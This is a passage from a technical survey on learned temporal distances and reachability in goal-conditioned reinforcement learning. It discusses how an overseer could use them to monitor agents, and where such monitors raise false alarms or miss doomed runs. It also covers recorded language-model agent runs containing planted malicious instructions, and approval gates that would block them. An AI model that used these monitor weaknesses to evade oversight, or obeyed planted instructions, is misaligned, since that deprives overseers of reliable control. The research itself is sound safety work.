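A quasimetric network first turns each state into a vector, then applies a fixed formula that satisfies the triangle inequality for any pair of vectors. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula of the metric residual network, or MRN. It splits the vectors x and y into N groups of coordinates and computes

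$$d(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[\max_m \max(0,\,x_{k,m}-y_{k,m}) + \lVert x_k-y_k\rVert_2\Big].$$

The second term is ordinary straight-line distance, which is the same in both directions. The first term counts only the coordinates that decrease from x to y, so it can differ with direction. For example, if the vector for Start is (3, 0) and the vector for Done is (0, 1000), the first term is 3 from Start to Done and 1,000 from Done to Start. The first term obeys the triangle inequality because a coordinate can't decrease more on a direct route than it does in total on a route through a waypoint.

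Wang and colleagues use interval quasimetric embeddings (IQE). Each coordinate gives an interval from the first vector's value up to the second's, or no interval if the second is lower. The distance within a group of coordinates is the total length its intervals cover, counting overlaps once. The triangle inequality holds because the intervals for the two legs of a detour together cover the interval for the direct route.

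### When luck looks like a choice

Wang and colleagues derive their method for deterministic environments. When outcomes depend on chance, the constraint on recorded steps is misleading because it treats every recorded step as one the agent could choose to take. In the data migration, some runs go from Start to Migrated in one step without a backup, so the constraint holds that distance to 1, and the distance from Start to Done comes out as 2. That estimate doesn't account for the one run in ten that goes from Start to Lost.

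Chowdhury and colleagues describe a teleporter that sends an agent to one of two places with equal odds. From one place the journey takes 2 steps, and from the other it takes 11. The recordings with and without the extra backup check had the same two lengths, but there the agent chose the slow route, so the optimal distance was 2. The agent cannot choose where the teleporter sends it, so no policy can average less than 6.5 steps. A method that uses only which states followed which cannot distinguish the two cases, and estimates a distance of 2 for both.

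Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the waypoint method described above has this fault. When actions have random outcomes, its estimate converges to the length of the luckiest route through the recorded steps, and more data doesn't correct it. To fix this, they add a one-step TD target that averages over an action's outcomes.

They also compared ten methods on four mazes with teleporters, where one of three random destinations is a dead end. Quasimetric RL had the lowest average success rate (14.2%) and their own method had the highest (42.2%). On a maze without teleporters, where a simple point had to reach goals by combining short recordings, quasimetric RL reached 84% and no other method exceeded 34%. The teleporters' randomness is probably not the only reason for quasimetric RL's low scores on those mazes, since it also did badly on several complex tasks without teleporters.

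### Temporal Metric Distillation

Temporal Metric Distillation, which Myers and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to estimate the optimal distance even when outcomes are random. It first trains a quasimetric network with contrastive learning, which gives the behavioural successor distance. It then applies two further rules to turn that distance into the optimal one.

The first rule, action invariance, uses the fact that the network also measures distances to and from a state paired with an action. The pair (s, a) means that the agent is in s and about to do a. Since the agent is free to choose any action, the rule sets the distance from s to (s, a) to zero. The triangle inequality then gives

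$$d(s,g) \le d(s,(s,a)) + d((s,a),g) = d((s,a),g)$$

for every action. A state can therefore be no farther from the goal than its best action, so the rule does the work of the minimum in TD learning.

The second rule makes each action's distance consistent with where the action leads:

$$e^{-d((s,a),g)} = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{-d(s',g)}\big].$$

The average covers all the outcomes of the action, so a lucky outcome no longer counts as something the agent can choose. For migrating without a backup, with γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.882, because the outcome Lost contributes nothing, and this is equivalent to 12.5 certain steps. Backing up first takes 3 certain steps, so the distance from Start to Done is 3, whereas quasimetric RL would give 2.

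Myers and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying these rules and the triangle inequality makes the distance converge to the optimal successor distance. The theorem requires recordings from a policy that visits every state and tries every action there. An agent working on a company's database should not behave this way and will never supply such recordings.

The practical version also departs from the theorem. It trains on the contrastive loss and both rules at once, with a fixed weight that Myers and colleagues choose according to how much stitching and randomness they expect. The contrastive loss keeps pulling the estimate towards the behavioural distance throughout training, so the result may not equal either that distance or the shortest one.

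On a teleporter maze with short recordings, Temporal Metric Distillation succeeded 29.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for quasimetric RL and 4.1% for contrastive RL. A plain TD method did better than all three, at 44.4%. On another teleporter maze, with recordings of a simulated four-legged robot exploring, Temporal Metric Distillation had the highest success rate, at 49.6%, and the plain TD method reached 32.0%.

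### Learning over several steps at once

Multistep quasimetric estimation, the method of Zheng and colleagues, replaces the next state in the consistency rule with a waypoint k steps later in the same recording:

$$e^{-d((s,a),g)} \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{k}\,e^{-d(s^w,g)}\big].$$

Distances now spread back k steps at a time. The program usually draws k at random, with an average of about 20, but one time in five it uses the next state (one in ten when it works from images). In a very large maze with a simulated humanoid, this mixture succeeded 26.5% of the time, compared with 0% when always using the next state and 1.7% when always jumping 50 steps.

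The drawback is that the stretch up to the waypoint reflects what the recorded agent did, including its detours. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the result is biased towards recorded behaviour, and their theorem guarantees less than the one for Temporal Metric Distillation. It shows that, in a small world where every action is on record, the resulting policy is at least as good as the one that made the recordings.

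Control improves substantially, as their success rates (in percent) on the longest mazes show. "Stitch" means that the recordings are short and the agent has to combine them.

| Maze task | Multistep | Temporal Metric Distillation | Quasimetric RL | Contrastive RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant, stitch | 59.2 | 9.1 | 49.7 | 0.0 |
| Four-legged robot, giant, stitch | 35.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
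| Humanoid, giant, stitch | 26.5 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Four-legged robot, colossal, full runs | 48.6 | 22.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Four-legged robot, colossal, stitch | 27.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Crossing the colossal maze takes up to 4,000 steps. Zheng and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on recordings that each contained a single task, such as putting a banana on a plate. The arm placed one object in 12 of 15 trials, two in a row in 10, three in 4, and four in 2. An ordinary TD method succeeded in 10, 4, 0 and 0 trials, respectively.

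### Good control does not certify a good distance

As with the contrastive methods, a high success rate doesn't show that the learned distance is accurate. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) give further evidence of this in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* They studied agents that receive each goal as a list of its distances from up to 256 landmarks. In a deterministic maze, they could compute those distances exactly and compare them with learned ones. They then replaced the list with random numbers that identified the goal's location but contained no information about distance.

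On antmaze-large, a TD-trained agent succeeded 30.0% of the time with the exact distances, 32.2% with the learned ones and 31.9% with the random codes. Adding noise to the exact distances also made little difference. Success fell by about 6 points, within the margin of error, even when the noise partly reversed the order of distant goals. Adding the same kind of random code to the agent's description of its own position raised success by about 40 points. The agent evidently used the goal code mainly to identify its goal.

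The experiment shows that an agent can do equally well with exact and with meaningless distances as input, though the margins of error are wide enough to hide a difference of several points. The agents still learned their own value function, so the result doesn't show that an agent can succeed when the distance it follows is bad. The tests also cover only navigation from numerical states.

An accurate distance estimate can also fail to produce good control. In *ChronoSRL*, the learned distance closely follows the agent's real travel time, but an agent trained only to reduce that distance learned nothing. The distance didn't account for reliability or indicate whether the robot would stay at the goal.

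### Comparing predicted steps with actual steps

Researchers test the learned distance directly less often than they report control scores. Ahn and colleagues collected near-optimal runs of 250 to 2,000 steps through large mazes and compared the true remaining distance at each point with the estimate from a TD-trained value function. The two matched closely near the goal, but farther away the estimated distance often rose while the agent was moving steadily closer.

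They measured this by comparing pairs of states 25 or 100 steps apart, depending on the robot, and counting how often the later state had the better value. It did in 71% to 91% of pairs, depending on the dataset, across four datasets. On the worst one, an overseer who checked the value twice, 100 steps apart, would have seen an almost perfect run appear to move away from the goal 29% of the time.

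Updating over blocks of 15 or 20 steps instead of single steps raised the share to 89–97%. Changing the discount factor to imitate the longer blocks did not help. These shares come from only five runs per dataset, and they measure whether the estimates are in the right order, not whether the step counts are accurate. Still, a TD-trained distance appears least reliable early in a long task, when an overseer would gain most from it.

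*ChronoSRL* learns distances from the goals that the agent reached and pushes its estimates for unreached goals to at least 1,000 steps. To test these estimates against behavioural distance, the paper started a robot from every free cell of a maze, let it walk to the same goal, and compared the predicted steps with the steps it still needed. The rank correlation was 0.93 in the hardest maze. Because the starting points differed, elapsed time alone would not reveal the remaining distance.

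The distance values were less reliable than their order. Pushing unreached goals away stretched the whole scale, so the distance could overestimate the remaining steps. The comparison included only walks that reached the goal, and Ahn and colleagues used only near-optimal runs, so neither test shows how the distance behaves when an agent gets stuck.

### What the gap could tell an overseer

*Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* defines a temporal advantage, which is the progress made over a stretch of k steps minus k:

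$$A = d(s_t,g) - d(s_{t+k},g) - k.$$

The method uses A to give efficient stretches of a recording more weight in training. If the distance is optimal and the environment is deterministic, −A is the number of steps the agent wasted. The detour to check the backup takes ten steps and brings the agent one step closer to Done, so A is 1 − 10 = −9.

The total waste over the rest of a successful run is the number of steps left in the run minus the optimal distance from the current state. On average, this equals the behavioural distance minus the optimal distance. At Backed-up, this gap is 6.5 − 2 = 4.5 steps, which matches an even chance of wasting nine. An overseer could therefore use the gap to predict how many more steps the agent is likely to waste. A large gap would suggest that a hint or a correction could save time. This is an inference from the definitions, since none of these papers uses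 the gap to monitor an agent.

An error in either distance would distort the gap between them. For the teleporter, quasimetric RL gives an optimal distance of 2, while the behavioural average is 6.5. The gap is again 4.5 steps, but here the agent wastes no steps and no hint could help. The gap would also be too large if the shortest route were stitched together from other agents' recordings and this agent couldn't follow it. It would be too small if the behavioural distance came only from runs that reached the goal, because it would then leave out the steps spent on failed attempts.

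## Can a monitor tell when a goal has become unreachable?

When an agent can no longer reach its goal, the correct temporal distance is infinite. Learned distances are nearly always finite, so a run that can no longer succeed can look like a slow one. To tell them apart, a monitor needs an estimate of reachability. Some methods learn the probability of reaching the goal, with or without a deadline. Others estimate whether the agent can undo an action, which is often easier to establish but doesn't determine whether the goal is still reachable. In the data migration, the agent can't undo any step of the careful course, but the goal becomes unreachable only if the data is lost.

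### Within k steps or not

The simplest estimator is a binary classifier. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, trained a network to judge whether two camera images are within k steps of each other. The training pairs come from the agent's own runs. Pairs at most k steps apart are positive examples, pairs separated by more than some multiple of k are negative examples, and pairs in between are left out.

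To encourage exploration, the agent receives a bonus when its current image is more than k steps from the earlier images in its memory. In newly generated mazes where the ordinary reward was very rare, agents with this bonus reached the goal at least twice as often as agents with an earlier curiosity method. The network scores the current image against each image in memory. In theory the program should use the highest score, but occasional errors by the network made this unreliable, so Savinov and colleagues used the 90th percentile instead.

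The classifier is a poor detector of dead ends for two reasons. First, it learns from the size of the time gap and ignores the order of the images, so if Lost comes one step after Start, it learns that Start is also one step from Lost. Second, every pair comes from a run that visited both images, as with the step-predicting network of Hartikainen and colleagues, so a negative answer means that the recorded agent took a long time, not that the journey is impossible.

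### A probability for every deadline

Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020), in *C-Learning*, make the number of steps an input. Their cumulative accessibility function C(s, a, g, h) is the probability of reaching goal g within h steps, if the agent is in state s and takes action a next. For the best possible policy, the program can compute it from the chances with one step fewer:

$$C^*(s,a,g,h) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} C^*(s',a',g,h-1)\Big].$$

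The function is 1 once the agent is at the goal, and 0 if no steps are left and the agent is anywhere else. The maximum covers what the agent can choose, and the average covers what it can't. In the data migration, the recursion gives these chances of reaching Done from Start:

| Steps left | Back up first | Migrate without a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.9 |

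Each column shows delay and loss separately. The point where the probability starts to rise shows how long the route takes, and its final level shows how often the route succeeds. From Lost, the probability is zero for every deadline. An overseer who has budgeted 50 more steps can look up the probability for h = 50.

The best action can change with the deadline. At Start, skipping the backup is the only way to finish with two steps left, but it is an unnecessary risk with three. Naderian and colleagues showed this on a simulated frozen lake, where the agent sometimes slips sideways and may fall into a hole. The agent took the direct path between the holes when given 6 steps, the minimum for reaching the goal, and went around them when given 24. Two other methods each learned only one route.

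The method chooses a deadline automatically by finding the highest probability of success available at any deadline, then taking the shortest deadline that achieves at least a fraction α of it. For the data migration, α = 0.9 selects two steps and the risky route, while α = 0.95 selects three steps and the careful one. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, but setting α makes that decision explicit.

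The probabilities may also be easier to learn than discounted values. Suppose the best action leads to the goal in 5 steps and another in 7. With γ = 0.99, their values are 0.951 and 0.932, so a small error can reverse their order. Their probabilities of reaching the goal within 5 steps are 1 and 0.

These are probabilities for an agent that always acts as well as possible. An overseer usually wants the probability for the agent being monitored, P(T ≤ h), where T is that agent's hitting time. If the agent behaves the same way whatever the deadline, this probability never falls as h increases. It may fall if the agent adjusts to the deadline. Naderian and colleagues give the example of a policy that avoids the goal when it has plenty of time.

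The test of the reachability estimates used a simulated car that can move forwards and backwards but turns only slightly at each step. Places directly beside the car are therefore hard to reach, and the true reachable region is shaped like a dumbbell. Judged by eye, the region on maps of the learned probabilities for 7, 15 and 25 steps had the expected shape and grew with the deadline. The measured results were for control. In a version with walls, the car reached 86% of its goals, compared with 51% for a Q-learning method. Neither result shows whether agents arrive nine times out of ten when the estimate is 0.9, which an overseer would need to know.

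### What discounting does to a dead end

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where N is the number of steps to y. This is the best achievable goal-conditioned value from the first section. If γ is exactly 1, it becomes the highest achievable probability of ever arriving:

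$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi P\big(N_\pi(x;y) < \infty\big).$$

Both are summaries of the probabilities for individual deadlines. For any one policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,P(T\le h).$$

The discounted value is thus a weighted average over all deadlines, with more weight on short ones when γ is small. Averaging mixes delay with loss, as the two routes from Start to Done show:

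| Summary | Back up first | Migrate without a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted value, γ = 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| The same in steps | 3 | 3 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.882 |
| The same in steps | 3 | 12.5 |
| Probability of ever arriving | 1 | 0.9 |
| Expected hitting time | 3 | infinite |
| Average over runs that arrive | 3 | 2 |

With γ = 0.9, the risky route is worth 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.729 and the careful route 0.9³ = 0.729. The discounted distance treats a 10% chance of losing the company's data as equivalent to one extra step of work. In general, a probability q of permanent loss costs

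$$\frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln\gamma}$$

extra steps. With γ = 0.99, the same 10% chance costs about 10.5 steps. That is more, but few companies would risk their database to save eleven commands. The exchange rate follows from a setting that engineers normally choose to make training work, without considering what a loss would cost.

A discount factor closer to 1 gives more weight to the risk that the goal becomes unreachable, but it also makes delay harder to measure. For a 10% chance of losing the goal to lower the value as much as a 1,000-step delay, γ has to be about 0.9999. Each step then changes the value by about 0.0001, which is probably less than the error of any network trained on realistic data. An overseer who cares about both delay and loss would do better with a separate number for each.

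The last two rows of the table don't solve the problem. Any chance of loss makes the expected hitting time infinite. The average over successful runs leaves out losses, so the risky route looks a step better than the careful one.

Reachability under the best policy can also warn too late. At Start, the probability of ever reaching Done is 1 because the agent could make a backup. It is 1 even for an agent that never makes one, and it falls to 0 only after the data are gone. To warn before the risky step, a monitor has to score the proposed action, which gives 0.9, or use the policy the agent actually follows.

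### Why dead ends are hard to learn

A recording of a failed run shows only that the agent hadn't reached the goal when the recording stopped, not that the goal was unreachable. If 30 independent runs pass through the same state and none reaches the goal, one can be 95% confident that the same kind of agent has less than about a 10% chance of reaching it from that state within a recording of the same length. A more skilful agent might still find a way, and a person might be able to restore lost data from a copy the agent didn't know about.

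Training by temporal differences also has trouble with dead ends. Lost leads only to itself, so if the recordings continue after the loss, each round of the update from the previous section adds one step to the estimated distance from Lost to Done. After 300 rounds, the estimate is 300 steps, which reflects only the length of training. With discounted costs and γ = 0.99, the value after 300 rounds is −95.1, which also converts to 300 steps. If the recordings stop at the moment of loss, the estimate for Lost is never updated directly, and the network's output depends on which other states Lost resembles.

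Other methods start by treating a goal as distant or unreachable. Quasimetric RL and *ChronoSRL* learn a large distance to a goal unless recorded behaviour shows a way to reach it. The program of Krakovna and colleagues initially treats every state as unreachable from every other, then revises this as the agent finds connections. These methods assign a large distance or a low reachability to a dead end, but they may do the same when a route exists that nobody has recorded. On an unfamiliar task, a monitor built this way would tend to raise false alarms, whereas one trained by temporal differences would tend to miss runs that can no longer succeed.

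Collecting more recordings is of limited help. Successful runs contain no dead ends by definition, so a model trained only on finished migrations gets no examples of Lost. Including failed runs helps, but competent agents rarely fail. If one migration in a hundred skips the backup and one in ten of those loses the data, a thousand recordings contain one loss on average.

Hindsight relabelling, a common way to get more training data, worsens the shortage of examples with unreachable goals. It treats a state that a run happened to reach as if it had been the goal. The agent reached every goal added this way, which biases the estimates when outcomes depend on chance. Naderian and colleagues use the method in deterministic environments and a modified version elsewhere.

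### Measuring everything an action puts out of reach

Krakovna and colleagues use reachability to discourage side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on the way to its destination. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward that compares the current state with a baseline, for example the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The simplest penalty, 1 − R(current; baseline), measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline from the current state.

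This penalty doesn't distinguish small irreversible changes from large ones. In the data migration, an agent that does nothing stays at Start, and no other state leads back there. With undiscounted reachability, making a backup therefore gets the maximum penalty of 1, the same as losing the data.

Their alternative, relative reachability, asks how many states have become harder to reach. It averages the loss of reachability over all states and ignores gains:

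$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\max\big(R(\text{baseline};s)-R(\text{current};s),\,0\big).$$

With Start as the baseline, the five-state example gives:

| Current state | Penalty for unreachable baseline | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Backed-up | 1 | 0.22 |
| Migrated | 1 | 0.42 |
| Done | 1 | 0.62 |
| Lost | 1 | 0.80 |

Losing the data now has the highest penalty, and finishing the job has the second highest, because the measure doesn't depend on which state is the goal and completing a task also closes off options. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by weighing the penalty against a reward for the task, so that an agent can still take irreversible steps the task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. An overseer without such a reward can't tell completion from disaster by the penalty alone.

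They tested the penalties on small grid worlds. In one, the agent could reach its goal faster by pushing a box into a corner, but could then never get the box out. With the simple penalty, the agent took this shortcut, because pushing the box in any direction received the maximum penalty. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

The agent's behavior also depends on the baseline used for the penalty. In another grid world, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the relative reachability penalty compared the current state with the starting state, agents took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been irreversible. Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removed this incentive. A monitor that uses the starting state as its baseline would likewise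 attribute changes made by other people to the agent.

Computing relative reachability exactly requires an estimate for every pair of states and a simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues consider this intractable beyond grid worlds and suggest using a set of representative states instead.

### Learning reversibility from the order of events

If an agent often moves back and forth between two states, recordings will contain them in both orders. If one always comes first, the way back may be closed. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, use this to estimate reversibility without labels. They train a classifier to predict which of two states from the same run came first. Its target, the precedence, is the probability that s′ came after s in runs that contain both:

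$$\psi_\pi(s,s') = P^\pi\big(t' > t \mid s_t=s,\; s_{t'}=s'\big).$$

The score of an action a in state s is then the average, over the states s′ it may lead to, of the probability that s came after s′:

$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\psi_\pi(s',s)\big].$$

A score near 0.5 means the two states occur in either order, so the agent can probably get back. An irreversible action always gets 0. A score of 0 doesn't prove that an action is irreversible, though, because an action also gets 0 if the agent could have gone back but never did.

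Grinsztajn and colleagues used the score to discourage irreversible actions during exploration. Separately, they used it to block any action that scored below a threshold. In synthetic tasks, they obtained agents that never failed and agents that caused no side effects, without giving the agents the task's reward.

A monitor that used only the order of states would be unable to distinguish progress from permanent failure, because successful work often goes in one direction only. Every careful migration visits Start, Backed-up, Migrated and Done in that order, so all its actions get a score of 0, the same as an action that leads to Lost.

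*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) lists four further weaknesses. The classifier may reflect the habits of the agent that made the recordings. It compares moments only within a fixed window, so it can miss a long route back to an earlier state. A single threshold applies to all actions, although some parts of a task may need a stricter one. The method also cannot undo a bad step once the agent has taken it.

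One method replaces the classifier with a moving average. Each action scores 1 if the agent returns to the state it left within K steps and 0 otherwise, and the average of these scores estimates the probability of return. This makes the time limit explicit and gives every action its own estimate. The estimates still depend on the agent's habits, because an agent that has no reason to go back will make every action look irreversible. The method also requires recognising an exact earlier state, which is easy in a small grid and much harder on a computer whose logs and clocks keep changing.

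Sorstkins and colleagues combined this estimate with a rollback that returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. In a grid world with a cliff, this reduced falls by more than 99.8%. They found in their comparisons that the rollback was the critical component. Because the simulator can undo a step after the agent has seen the result, the experiment mainly shows that being able to undo actions is useful. It is weak evidence that the estimate recognises irreversible actions.

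### Asking a person where the run was lost

A person can supply the information that recordings lack. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to request help when stuck, for example after an arm had dropped an object off the table. A classifier estimates whether the current state is reversible, meaning the agent can still get back to where runs begin. When the classifier's output falls below 0.5, the agent requests a reset. A person then resets the scene and labels the latest run, and the classifier trains on those labels.

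The person doesn't have to label every state, because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so each run changes from reversible to irreversible at most once. The program finds that change by binary search, asking the person about the middle state first and discarding half of the remaining run after each answer. A run of 500 steps takes about nine questions. In a maze with trenches that the agent couldn't leave, 3,260 labels were enough for 200,000 states.

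The definition of reversibility suits a robot that practises the same task repeatedly. Xie and colleagues assume that a good policy never leaves the states from which the robot can return to the beginning, which is false for the data migration. The labelling method would also work with a more useful question, which is whether the run could still have succeeded from a given state. Once success becomes impossible it stays impossible, so there is again at most one turning point. An overseer could find where success became impossible in a failed 500-step run by asking nine questions, if somebody can answer them.

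On two simulated manipulation tasks, the robots requested 80 and 124 resets during training, about one per 25,000 steps. When Xie and colleagues added a similar rule for requesting help to the precedence method of Grinsztajn and colleagues, that method needed significantly more resets, so the labels evidently added information beyond the order of events.

But the number of requests doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy. In the maze, the classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible but marked everywhere else as stuck, including places from which the agent could easily return. This helped training by keeping the agent on the useful path. An overseer relying on the classifier, though, would get a false alarm whenever an agent took an unusual but workable route.

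After the classifier had flagged a state in the maze, the agent moved at random for the rest of the run. This produced more varied examples of irreversible states, and the agent learned less efficiently without it. Such random actions would be unacceptable in a live database. Xie and colleagues add that the classifier may make mistakes when irreversible states first appear late in training, and that the method still needs thousands of labels.

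### Declaring reversibility tool by tool

When an agent works through software tools, its actions are calls to named functions, many of which are documented, so people can list in advance which ones the agent can undo. Several papers from 2026 do this for agents built on language models, but none of their methods learns a distance or the probability of reaching a goal.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study agents whose users change their instructions mid-task. They sort an agent's actions into four classes. Some change nothing, such as reading a file. Some have an exact inverse, such as creating a file. Compensable actions have no exact inverse but have an acceptable remedy, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. The rest are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of some data. Zhai and colleagues prove that no algorithm can fully satisfy a new instruction if it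 conflicts with an irreversible action the agent has already taken. The proof follows almost directly from the definition.

They also define a task's reversibility ratio, the share of its available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. An overseer can calculate the ratio before a run starts but can learn little from it about that run, because an agent with one irreversible tool among ten may use that tool at every step or not at all.

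When one program receives a new instruction, it goes back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with it and has no exact inverse. In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as those from starting over, while the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer steps. The tools were simulated and already labeled by class, so the experiment shows how much correct labels help but not how often people would label real tools correctly.

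*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to block actions before they happen. An expert specifies how to reverse each tool's effects and assigns one weight for confidence in the remedy and another for what it fails to restore. Before a call that would change something, the program looks for a sequence of calls that would undo it. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the original call if that score is below 0.80. For example, if the expert gives cancelling a booking a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76, so the program blocks the booking.

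This score isn't a probability of recovery. Ten steps that each score 0.85 still give an overall score of 0.85. If the scores were independent probabilities of undoing each step, the chance of undoing all ten would be about 20%.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with six language models. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, but the strongest model fell from 0.66 to 0.54. On the shop tasks, another strong model fell from 0.46 to 0.21. One possible explanation is that a capable agent usually acts correctly, so the gate's refusals are more likely to stop useful work. The experiment doesn't establish this, and task reward doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

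*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) contains the largest collection of labels, covering 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. Its five classes run from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). An action belongs in R1 (exact restoration) only if somebody has recorded the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

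Assigning these classes takes judgement. Zhai and colleagues count sending an email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put intentionally sending content to outsiders in R4, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. Even within one scheme, agreement was limited. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 matched the draft. Of the rest, 67 moved to a more severe class and 6 to a less severe one. The draft also differed from the tools' own safety hints for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared.

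Waghmare and Sufi then applied their rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs, some of which contained planted malicious instructions. They could identify the harmful action in 29 runs where an attack succeeded. A gate based on the classes, with an extra rule about data leaving the system, would have asked for approval before all 29 actions. A simpler gate that only distinguishes reading from writing would have caught 18. The first gate would have caught the other 11 only because it treated retrieving a web page as a possible leak, so those catches provide little evidence about reversibility. On the harmless runs, each gate would have interrupted the user about 1.6 times per run.

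### Testing whether the undo works

A label's accuracy depends on the recovery procedure behind it, and Waghmare and Sufi tested several of these procedures. In Git, a system that records versions of files, the draft classed saving a commit as fully restorable because a standard command undoes it. This worked for ordinary commits, but when the agent committed in the middle of merging two versions, the command restored the files and lost the record that a merge was under way.

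Restoring the earlier state can also do new damage. In one test, an agent edited a file and another person then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits. A procedure that compared all three versions of the file removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve. In the database tests, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also erased a row that someone else had added in the meantime.

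These tests show that a tool's name isn't enough to determine whether its effects are reversible. That also depends on what the agent saved beforehand and what other people have done since. The tests used small, artificial files and databases chosen to check particular claims, so they don't measure how often recovery fails in practice.

The data migration has the same property. The command that moves the data could be identical at Start and at Backed-up, but a copy to restore exists only at Backed-up. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme can account for this difference. A call may get the milder class R1 if the system first confirms that it has saved the earlier state, and otherwise keeps its more severe class. A monitor with this rule could interrupt the agent at Start, before it moves the data without a backup.

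## What does one number mean when a task can branch?

The data migration has two routes and one way to finish, but most real tasks branch in more ways. The agent may take a long or short route by chance, many end states may count as success, and the agent may be free to do subtasks in any order. Good work also includes detours. A single distance leaves out different information in each case.

Much of the research avoids the first problem by assuming that the environment is deterministic. Chowdhury and colleagues note that work on learning from recordings usually makes this assumption unless stated otherwise. Arrival time then isn't random, and the best policy takes the shortest route.

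### Routes of different length

Suppose an agent starts a software build. Half the time, the system has a stored copy of the result and the build finishes in 2 steps. Otherwise, it takes 20. The agent can't influence which happens, and can't tell until the second step.

The shortest possible run is 2 steps and the average is 11. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is the average of 0.9² and 0.9²⁰, which is 0.466 and converts to 7.25 steps. No run takes 11 steps or 7.25. As long as the build is unfinished, the three numbers change as follows:

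| Steps taken | Shortest | Average | Discounted, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 11 | 7.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

At the second step, the average jumps from 10 to 18 for the slow builds, although the agent has done nothing wrong, and drops from 10 to 0 for the fast builds. A correct average falls by exactly one per step when taken over all possible outcomes, so if it falls faster on one branch, it must fall more slowly or rise on another.

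An overseer who has only the discounted value can still put a limit on the odds. *SUN* (2026), a paper on how agents explore, proves that if a run ends when it reaches the goal, then

$$P(T\le n) \ge V - \gamma^{\,n+1}.$$

For the build, this bound guarantees at least a 36% chance of finishing within 20 steps, but the true chance is 100%. For a deadline of 2 steps, the bound is negative and therefore useless. It never exceeds 46.6%, however long the deadline.

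### Predicting how likely each arrival time is

The natural remedy is to predict a probability for each number of steps. *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Akella, 2023) explains why training a network directly on step counts doesn't work when outcomes depend on chance. As Venkattaramanujam and colleagues also point out, the usual squared-error loss makes the network predict the mean of its labels, so it would predict 11 steps for the build.

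Akella shows that such a network is equivalent to a classifier whose probabilities over step counts must sum to 1, which means assuming that the agent will reach the goal. Like the step-predicting network of Hartikainen and colleagues, this network averages only over runs that reach the goal, so a risky action can look better than a safe one.

These averages can violate the triangle inequality too. In one of Akella's examples, a run from state 1 either goes to state 2 or takes a longer route that reaches the goal in three steps. From state 2, the run either reaches the goal in one step or gets stuck. If the two outcomes at each branch are equally likely, the distance is 1 from state 1 to state 2 and 1 from state 2 to the goal, but 2.67 from state 1 to the goal. Half of the runs through state 2 get stuck and drop out of the average, which gives the three-step runs more weight.

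Akella's alternative estimates, separately for each t, the chance that the agent will be at the goal exactly t steps from now. It does this by training a classifier to tell the state t steps later from a random state. The estimates don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low if the agent will probably never arrive, or many can be high if it arrives and stays. For the build, assuming that finished runs stay finished, the correct values are 0 at one step, 0.5 from 2 to 19 steps, and 1 from 20 steps on, which shows both routes. As with other contrastive methods, the classifier measures these chances relative to how common the goal is in the data, and an overseer would have to correct for that.

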